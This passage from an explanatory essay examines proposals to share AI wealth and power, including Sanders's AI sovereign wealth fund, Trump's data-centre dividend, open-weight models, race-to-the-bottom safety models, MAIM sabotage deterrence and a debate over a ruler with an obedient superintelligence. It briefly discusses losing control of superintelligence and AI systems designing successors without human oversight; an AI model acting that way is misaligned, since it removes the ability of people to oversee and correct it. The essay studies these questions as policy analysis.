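Sen. Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake and the votes that come with it. His bill, announced on 18 June 2026 in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. He estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

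According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, so the public would own half of only the AI part. A seven-member commission would run the fund, with no more than four members from the same party. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

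The commission would use its votes to block decisions that it thought would harm Americans. The bill takes half of a company's equity in exact proportion to existing interests, which suggests that a founder could not avoid the transfer by holding a special class of shares. At SpaceX, the public would get half of the shares that carry ten votes each. It is less clear what would happen to Anthropic's single Class F share.

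In *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill had not become law by early December 2026 and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

The idea is more popular with the public. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports a survey of 1,690 American adults by the polling firm Verasight, in which 69 per cent supported the transfer of stock. Support was 64 per cent when the question mentioned Sanders. In the same survey, 81 per cent thought the government should be able to block the release of risky AI systems. This is only one poll, and support might fall once opponents explained that pension savers also own the companies.

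### Whether the dividend could be paid

The fund could not sell its shares, so the $1,000 payment would depend on dividends that the companies may not pay. Cameron objects that technology companies usually reinvest their profits, and that a 5 per cent dividend is about ten times what they typically pay. At the typical rate, each American would receive about $100 a year. Sanders concedes that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

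Cameron concludes that the government can use its shares to regulate the companies or to raise money, but cannot keep doing both. This seems too strong, since an owner with half of the votes could press for larger dividends without selling anything. But the companies would then have less to spend on chips and research, as Cameron points out, and slower growth would reduce later dividends. Sanders might accept slower growth because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. However, the $7 trillion valuation assumes rapid growth, so it is probably too high for a fund that used its votes to press for larger dividends.

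Sanders also claims that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would own half of the companies and so would bear half of any loss. If their value halved, even the full 5 per cent dividend would be only about $500.

The Center Square quotes other critics, policy analysts who think the tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push work abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. This should stop companies from moving only on paper, but it would do less to stop investors from funding a new company in another country.

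Taxes on spending might raise money with less disruption. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) find that a consumption tax could become a government's main source of revenue if AI displaces human labour. An owner who pays no wages and receives no dividends still pays this tax when she buys a house or a yacht. But the tax could fail later if AI systems did most of the production and used most of the resources, because human consumption would then be a small part of the economy.

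Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a forest or a fishery. Suppose a $100 billion stock of machines grows by 30 per cent in a year. A tax of $5 billion at the end of the year leaves $125 billion to grow the next year, while a tax of $25 billion leaves $105 billion. The best rate depends on how much people value income now compared with income later. Someone who has just lost her job may reasonably want a higher tax now than someone with savings.

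### Payments to people near data centres

Trump has so far relied on persuasion. In late September 2026 he met about 40 technology leaders and suggested that companies pay bonuses to teachers and dividends to people who live near data centres. IANS's *Trump pitches dividends from AI data centres* (2026) reports that he announced no formal programme, required no funding and set no amount. On 21 October he repeated the request in a post, telling companies to "MAKE DEALS" with the towns that host them, according to The News International's *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities* (2026).

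The request came as local opposition to data centres was growing and congressional elections were approaching. The towns have some bargaining power because a company usually needs local permission to build. A generous payment to residents would cost the company little, though people elsewhere in the country would receive nothing. Paying $10,000 a year to each person in a town of 5,000 would cost $50 million a year, or 0.5 per cent of the price of a $10 billion data centre.

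Money may not be enough to win people over. Collins (2026) notes in *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side* that residents who received an earlier offer of $10,000 called it a bribe. A town also has less bargaining power after a data center is built, because it can no longer refuse permission and may depend on the taxes. It would therefore need a binding contract before construction, which Trump's request leaves each town to negotiate by itself.

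Trump has also considered a national stake in AI companies. In June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", and in an October interview he said he might take shares for the government. He had not formally proposed this.

### The payments and who would control them

The table uses the assumptions given earlier, and Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share.

| Plan | Estimated payment | Who would control the shares or money |
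|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $10 a year per American | Anthropic |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $16 a year per American | The founders and the causes they choose |
| Musk and SpaceX's two shares | $255 per child, once | Families own the shares, while Musk controls SpaceX |
| Musk's promised yearly share | $127 a year per child | The same |
| 5 per cent of one $1 trillion company | $7 a year per American | The government |
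| Sanders's fund with a 5 per cent dividend | About $1,010 a year per American | A seven-member public commission |
| Sanders's fund with a 0.5 per cent dividend | About $100 a year per American | The same |
| Trump's data-centre dividend | No amount set | Each company and town |

None of these payments would replace a wage. Even $1,010 is only about what each Alaskan received from the state's oil fund in 2025. To pay every American $12,000 a year, a fund that paid out 5 per cent a year would have to be worth about $83 trillion, nearly twelve times Sanders's estimate. The companies would probably have to take over a large part of the world economy for the fund to be worth that much.

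Trammell and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, ranked plans by how much control they give citizens. Anthropic's fund and its founders' gifts belong at the bottom, with philanthropy. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy alone, since the wealthy could stop giving whenever their relations with one another changed. Trump's dividend would rank similarly low unless a town had an enforceable contract. Amodei's tax-funded basic income would rank slightly higher.

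Sanders's bill and OpenAI's proposal would both create sovereign wealth funds, but Sanders would use the public's shares to influence the companies, while OpenAI emphasises the income. One advantage of a public fund over a tax is that it can collect dividends wherever a company moves. Musk's gift resembles universal basic capital, in which citizens own the shares themselves, but it covers only children and a single company.

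The ranking places universal basic capital above a public fund, but a child with two SpaceX shares has much less influence than a voter whose government owns half of the company. The number of shares and the votes attached to them can matter more than whether people own them directly.

Trammell and Ho also ask why a government should hand out capital when it could hand out cash and let people buy shares. One answer is that people might save too little, and the restriction on selling Musk's shares would partly prevent that. Another is that widely held capital may protect everyone from a few owners with too much influence. That protection requires meaningful voting power, which neither Anthropic's non-voting stock nor Musk's small gift would provide.

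### Sharing with people in other countries

About 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States, and most of these plans would pay them nothing. If Sanders's fund divided its full dividend among all 8.3 billion people, each would receive about $42 a year. That would matter little in Norway but would be about two weeks' income for someone on the World Bank's extreme poverty line. Anthropic's fund and the company's founders could choose to give money abroad. On the assumptions above, the fund's payout would come to 42 cents for each person in the world.

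Sanders defends his bill partly by arguing that AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity". This reasoning would entitle people in every country to a share, not only Americans, as a similar argument by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh implies. His bill might leave some foreigners worse off, because foreign shareholders would lose half their AI stock and receive none of the dividends.

Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examined the alternatives in a 2025 study, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. They identify three ways to share:

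- **Resources**, such as computing power and data, which help a country build or adapt its own systems.
- **Access to AI systems**, for example through subsidised use or models that people can download.
- **Money** from the sale of AI products and services.

Some supporters of sharing AI wealth want to speed up development in poorer countries, some want those countries to make their own technological choices, and others want to strengthen alliances or win cooperation on safety. The motive affects which method makes sense. Cash is enough to reduce poverty, but a country that wants independence needs computers, skilled people and models that a foreign company cannot switch off. A leading state that shares to gain allies has an interest in keeping them dependent on its services, because that makes them easier to influence.

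Bostrom (2025) proposes a model called "open global investment", in which companies develop AGI and people around the world can buy their shares. Foreign investors would then have a reason to want the leading companies to succeed. Governments would still regulate the companies and could add international agreements. Bostrom thinks the model is more practical than many rival proposals, but it does little for people with no savings to invest. Anthropic's listing also shows that investors, wherever they live, can share in a company's profits without getting real control of it.

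International programmes remain very small. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million to support AI in the public interest. That is about 5 cents per person worldwide. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a $3 billion fund, about 36 cents per person, to help developing countries acquire AI skills and computing power. Neither would give people abroad a claim on AI companies' profits.

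Some countries may be able to claim a share of AI wealth from their own companies. South Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in May 2026 that the benefits of AI "must also go to the public". He spoke after workers at Samsung Electronics, a leading maker of memory chips, had threatened an 18-day strike, which they suspended when the government intervened. South Koreans have bargaining power because the AI industry needs their chips and Samsung still needs its workers. Most countries don't supply anything that would be as hard for AI companies to replace.

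### What open-weight models share

Open-weight models already give people abroad access to AI without any government having to vote for it. Anyone with suitable computers can download and change one, and the developer cannot take it back. This counts as power sharing under the definitions used here, even if the developer releases the model only to win customers or weaken a competitor.

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models available to the public. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so the gap depends partly on the task.

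These estimates leave out models that companies do not release to everyone. Only selected users had access to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon when it reached the top of a leading index in late October. Anthropic used an unreleased model to find the counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a famous question in mathematics. The most advanced companies are therefore more than three months ahead of the public, but outsiders cannot tell how much more.

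A country that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep using it even if its developer never releases another model. This protects its schools and hospitals from a foreign company that raises prices or withdraws its service. It offers less protection against a rival with much better AI, because the downloaded model will become outdated as newer ones are developed. To keep up, the country would need developers to keep publishing new models, or it would need the means to build its own.

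## What the cases have in common and what they imply for a leader in AI

Developers who publish their AI models today can stop when it no longer suits them, and holders of other advantages have stopped sharing them for the same reason. The table compares the main cases by the features most likely to matter for AI. "Control" means power sharing.

| Case | What the holder shared | How freely | Cost to the holder | Did it need the recipients? | Could others catch up or do harm? | Did the sharing last? |
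|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1946 offer | Control, but only on paper | Freely, on strict terms | A short lead | No | Both | It never began |
| Bomb designs for Britain, 1958 | Control | It paid the giver | Small | As an ally | Britain already had the bomb | Yes |
| Civilian reactors | Use | It paid the giver | Small | As allies and customers | Some could, such as India | Yes, with conditions |
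| Marshall Plan | Income | It paid the giver | About 1% of output a year | As allies and markets | Europe could compete in trade | Until 1952, as planned |
| Intelsat | Income, use and control | It paid the giver | Votes and some contracts | Yes, for ground stations | Europe could catch up slowly | Until 2001 |
| British vote | Control | Partly under threat | Higher taxes, mostly later | Yes, as workers | The poor could revolt | Yes |
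| Campaign against the slave trade | An end to a great harm | Under pressure from voters | Up to 1.78% of income a year | No | Foreign planters gained | Yes |
| Foreign aid | Income | Mostly freely | 0.26% of income in 2025 | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, with deep cuts |
| Giving Pledge | Income | Freely | Large, but easy to afford | No | No | Mostly unfulfilled so far |
| Norway's oil fund | Income, and control through votes | By law | High taxes on oil companies | Yes, as voters and workers | No | Yes |
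| Alaska's dividend | Income | By law | Less money for services | Yes, as voters | No | Yes, but much reduced |
| HIV drugs | Use and know-how | Others copied first, and licences came later | Small, apart from the risk to prices elsewhere | No | Copiers could compete | The know-how did, the aid less so |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Mainly use | Freely, but late | Fewer early doses at home | Little | Copiers could compete | Until the emergency ended |
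| Seabed minerals | Income and technology | By treaty, which many payers refused | Unknown | For legal title | Other miners could compete | Governments rewrote it first |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Income | Freely, in advance | Possibly trillions of dollars | No | No | Until 2025 |

Sharing lasted longest where those providing the benefits depended on people who wanted it to continue, whether or not those people were the recipients. British ministers needed almost nothing from enslaved people, but they needed the support of Dissenting voters, whose pressure helped keep the campaign against the slave trade going for sixty years. Foreign aid has no equally determined group of voters behind it, which may be why governments could cut it so quickly.

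The cost of sharing explains less. By the highest estimate, the campaign against the slave trade cost about seven times as large a share of national income as foreign aid did in 2025. Yet foreign aid lost nearly a quarter of its funding in a year.

Leading states shared control of a technology mainly when they expected to lose their lead or had already lost it. The US offer to give up its atomic bombs, its nuclear help to Britain in 1958 and the terms of Intelsat all fit this pattern. The extension of the vote in Britain fits less well, because part of the elite expected better government from a larger electorate.

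It also mattered whether the holder could take back what it gave. Know-how, such as how to make HIV drugs, is harder to take back than money. But even shared power can be taken back, as it was when many Frenchmen lost the vote in 1850.

### Safety in a race

Most of these holders could take their time, but a leader in AI may have competitors close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can lead teams to take risks that leave all of them worse off. Bova and colleagues added the Windfall Clause to its model, in which a less careful team is faster but more likely to cause a disaster. Enmity in the model ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind losing, to 1, for a team that finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

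Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. By cutting its safety a little, a team becomes more likely to win, which is worth more to it if its enmity is high. But if it does win, a disaster is also more likely. The two effects balance when

safety = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

up to a maximum of 1, which rules out a disaster. Here μ is the highest capability a team could have, so a large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams when μ is 1.

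| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and no information, the risk is 60 per cent instead of zero. The race is also more dangerous when teams have information than when they have none, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams or merging them.

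A promise to share the prize works like lower enmity. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 each promise to give half of the prize to causes that both teams value as much as their own gain. The loser now gets half of what it wanted, so its enmity effectively falls to 0.5 by the formula of Bova and colleagues. If nobody knows who is ahead, the risk of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero, and each team's expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.75. If everybody knows, the risk falls only from 67 to 42 per cent.

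The teams also have to believe the promise. If each thinks the winner has only an even chance of paying, enmity is effectively 0.75, and the risk without information is still 33 per cent. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the courts that should enforce its promise.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies how fast companies choose to go. In the main example, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Half of the total value at stake goes to whichever company wins the market, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. These starting figures are assumptions, and the model works out how other arrangements would change the risk:

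- If only a quarter of the value depended on winning, the risk would fall to about 49 per cent. The companies could achieve this by agreeing to split half of the winner's prize equally.
- If one company slowed down alone, its competitors would slow only partly, and the risk would be 57 per cent.
- If a common rule set the pace that was best for all three together, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent.

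If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast the companies work. Gan therefore expects that it will not slow the race, though better safety work could still reduce the risk.

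Gan also finds that if each company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the common pace. In that case, sharing the technology itself would make the race safer. But real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Both models assume that competitors calculate correctly, but people may react more strongly to losing than the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race, although this result came from exploratory analysis and the race was much simpler than a real one.

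### When a rival's gain is dangerous

A leader may also refuse to share because the recipient could use its gains against it. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that this fear often prevents cooperation between states, even when both would profit. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as

*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is how much it minds the gap. Suppose a deal would bring one country 10 and its partner 30. If *k* is 0.25, the deal is worth 5 to the first country, which accepts. If *k* is 1, the deal is worth −10, and the country refuses.

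Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that such fears matter most when there are only two important states. When there are many, a country that refuses a profitable deal falls behind all those that accept similar ones. His argument is good for ordinary trade but weaker for advanced AI, where the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else.

Robert Powell, also in 1991, explained why *k* might be high in some situations and low in others. In his model, states care only about their own wealth, but they may go to war later. A state refuses an uneven deal if the losses from war would be small enough to make war worth considering, because its partner could use the larger gain to conquer it. It can safely accept the same deal if the losses would be too great for anyone to start a war.

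Powell's explanation fits the cases well. The United States shared satellites and reactors much more readily than bombs, and its aid to Western Europe strengthened countries that were unlikely to attack it. A leader in AI could likewise send medicines or cash abroad with little danger to itself, but computer chips and model weights are easier to turn into military power.

Nuclear weapons currently make it far too risky to attack a great power. If AI allowed one country to find and destroy another's nuclear forces, even a modest difference in gains could become dangerous. Drexler accepts that abundance would not remove this danger.

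### How a growing lead could start a war

War destroys wealth, so there is usually some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting. James Fearon asked in 1995 why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that they hide their strength and bluff. Another is that a country growing stronger cannot guarantee it will keep a fair bargain later, which is called the commitment problem. Powell argued in 2006 that this problem makes large, rapid shifts in power especially likely to cause wars.

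Suppose a leader and a follower have 100 units of income to divide this year and 900 over all later years. Each has an even chance of winning a war today. The war would destroy a fifth of the income and give the winner the rest, so each expects 400 from fighting, compared with 500 from an equal division.

Next year, however, the leader's AI will cut the follower's chance of winning to 10 per cent. The follower will then expect only 72 from a war, and the leader will have no selfish reason to offer it more. Even if the leader hands over all of this year's income, the follower will end up with 172, which is less than it expects from attacking now.

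If the follower's chance of winning fell only to 45 per cent, it could expect 324 later. With this year's 100 it would have 424, and both sides could avoid a war. In this example, the leader cannot offer enough today to make up for a fall of more than about 8 percentage points. A lead that grows quickly is therefore more dangerous than one that grows slowly, even if both eventually reach the same size.

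The leader could avoid the war by giving the follower something that preserves its bargaining power, as the vote did for the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. A working copy of the leader's AI might do this, but a promise of money next year would not. A more destructive war would also be easier to avoid. If fighting destroyed 90 per cent of the income, attacking now would be worth only 50, and the leader could easily pay the follower to stay at peace. The greatest danger might come from a follower that expects its nuclear weapons to become useless soon and thinks it can stop the leader with a limited attack.

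### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They hope the threat of such a limited attack can create stability, since it could persuade the leader to hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also think states might eventually negotiate over how to share the benefits of AI.

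*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat is realistic because large data centres are hard to hide or bury, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips. A rival could begin with small disruptions and do more damage if the project continued. One possible trigger is a large group of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja think states that face this threat would have a reason to accept inspections, which could support a formal agreement.

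Critics have raised several objections:

- **The threat may not deter.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation point out that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as it would if a rival sabotaged it.
- **There may be too little time.** David Abecassis warns that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks.
- **Rivals may not know when to act.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress.
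- **Sabotage may not work well enough.** MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that it could reliably stop a project.

An example shows when Rehman's objection holds. Suppose holding back is worth 10 to a leader and dominance is worth 100. If sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten and only returns the leader to 10, trying for dominance is worth 19 on average. The threat of sabotage deters the leader only if a failed attempt leaves it with 0 or less. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that failure would be that damaging, because the leader would have to spend heavily on protection and face further attacks. They may be right, but each attack would also bring the two states closer to war.

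They answer Abecassis by citing projections that automated research would take months or years to reach superintelligence. That would give a rival time to respond, provided it noticed when the research began. They also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons that Wildeford and Delaney make in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage would come before the leader had finished its system and could work even if nobody knew who was responsible. Deterrence also doesn't always need an exact threshold. The United States has never specified how large a cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that limit.

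The threat is probably strong enough to worry a leader but too unreliable to depend on. It would also mainly help states able to carry it out. China might obtain inspections or a share of the benefits this way, but Kenya could not.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that holding back is in a leader's own interest. Americans who want to race for superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and identifies three dangers that follow from them.

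If governments understand what is at stake, rivals may attack before the project is finished. If AI improves fast enough to overwhelm every army, its developers will have little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge would gain the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it won the race. Secrecy would increase this danger, because the public could not oversee the project.

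Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Even imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

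The conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would have to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before it held back itself. If it were worth 12, the state would race whatever its rival did. A government that expected to control superintelligence might well value racing alone at around 12.

A government could also decide to race while taking the danger seriously. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence otherwise, and considers that as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent if falling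 behind seemed intolerable. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement that lowers the chance of the other side building superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman think states could check such an agreement, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from ordinary civilian AI. The second reason is weaker than the first, because companies may reach superintelligence by improving the same general-purpose models they sell to the public. Katzke and Futerman also concede that more efficient methods could make checking harder. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state was keeping the agreement without revealing how capable it was, because knowledge of capabilities made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

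An agreement to hold back would keep any one state from getting far ahead, which would preserve the others' bargaining power. The states would still have to negotiate separately over sharing income and technology.

### A ruler with nothing to fear

If nobody manages to restrain the leader, one person or a small group might control a superintelligence that obeys them. The AI safety writer Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it debated online in 2026 what such people would do. Both would rather nobody built an obedient superintelligence, but they disagree about whether it would be worse in a few hands or in many.

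Herd argues that past rulers mistreated people mainly because they wanted their land or labour, feared being overthrown, or did not know what was happening. One of his examples is a Soviet regional party chief who promised to triple meat production. Officials slaughtered so many animals to reach the target that they crippled production in later years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have honest information, no need for human labour and no rivals to fear.

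Such a ruler could also be generous while giving up almost nothing. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that a ruler with centuries to reflect in safety would probably become kinder. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10 per cent for the people most likely to gain control. He stresses that he is very uncertain about these figures.

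In reply, cousin_it points out that people have usually fared worse under rulers who were less accountable to them. Leopold II treated Belgians fairly well while his regime in the Congo committed atrocities. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence could get without forced labour. But cousin_it notes that the early United States took Native Americans' land even though it didn't need their labour. A ruler who needed nothing from people might force his religion on them, or prefer to replace them with creatures more to his liking.

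Critics of Herd's argument also doubt that the ruler would become kinder:

- **Selection.** Ruthless people may be more likely to win a struggle for control of AI. Herd accepts that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, but expects most of the likely winners to improve once they are safe.
- **Flattery.** Many rulers want advisers who agree with them, and may demand the same of their AI. Herd replies that a ruler would have to ask for flattery deliberately and would remember having done so.
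- **Complacency.** People often improve because failure or criticism forces them to. One critic compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and never has to grow up.
- **Present behaviour.** Rich societies could already prevent much of their homelessness and do not, which cousin_it takes as evidence of how good people are by nature.

Several people might also each end up with a superintelligence. cousin_it expects those who spend the least on ordinary people to win, because they would have more resources left for competing. Herd thinks such a struggle would be short, and that even 1 per cent of a rapidly growing economy would make everyone richer than ever before.

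Herd is right that the worst motives of past rulers might disappear, but there is very little evidence for his estimates because no ruler in history has been completely secure. The living signatories of the Giving Pledge are about as safe and comfortable as people can be, and most have kept more than half their wealth. Even on Herd's figures, the risk of a horrible outcome could be as high as one in ten, and nobody could remove the ruler afterwards. His good outcomes would also fall short of a golden age in one respect, because everyone else would depend on one person's kindness unless the ruler later gave up power.

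Herd's strongest argument is against the alternative, wide access to AI. He supports wide access until AI can threaten humanity's survival, but fears that after that, anyone with a copy could use it to invent weapons or build a still more powerful AI. Defenders would then have to stop every kind of attack, including those nobody had yet imagined. Governments could try to watch everyone who had a computer or a factory, but the people running the surveillance would then have the same concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent.

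In cousin_it's view, defences will improve too. If somebody makes a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI can find a cure, and a police drone can shoot down an assassin's drone. This seems plausible for many weapons, but defences would have to work against nearly all of them. Herd's argument is therefore a good reason to restrict the most dangerous systems. It is a weaker reason to let one person control them, since a group that must agree could impose the same restrictions. Herd himself thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one ruler.

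### Whether the same conditions would hold for AI

A leader could share the use of AI more easily than reactors or vaccines because software costs almost nothing to copy, although each copy needs chips and electricity to run. The leader could also pay people an income. Sharing control would be as hard as in the earlier cases, because the danger of misuse is a sound reason to keep control and a leader could also use it as an excuse.

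AI companies still answer to voters, courts, investors and local governments. A leader with a decisive advantage could ignore most of them, so the way it shared benefits might resemble foreign aid or the Giving Pledge more than the extension of the vote. Foreign aid and the Giving Pledge have both helped people, but the donors gave much less than they could afford.

If AI makes the leader enormously rich, providing a decent income for everyone could take a tiny share of its wealth. During a race, though, a leader with a close rival may feel unable to spare the money, because it could buy chips instead. Giving up control would remain a major sacrifice however rich the leader became.

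Of these conditions, AI seems most likely to change **a leader's need for other people**. Leaders today need foreign chipmakers, skilled staff, paying customers and, in a democracy, a majority of voters. If machines replaced workers, soldiers and officials, a leader might need very few people, which is the fear behind the intelligence curse. Foreign chipmakers would also lose their influence once the leader could make its own chips.

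Open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones, so rivals can still catch up. If the gap stays that small, a leader may make the kind of bargain that the United States made over Intelsat. If AI speeds up AI research, the gap could widen quickly, which would weaken the leader's reason to bargain and give rivals a reason to attack early.

**Whether the sharing would last.** A country can keep a model it has downloaded, but the model will become outdated. Voting shares and legal claims last longer if courts and police enforce them against the leader. The leader's partners can best demand these shares and claims while the leader still needs their chips, workers or consent. They would have to obtain them before machines could replace the people who enforce the law.
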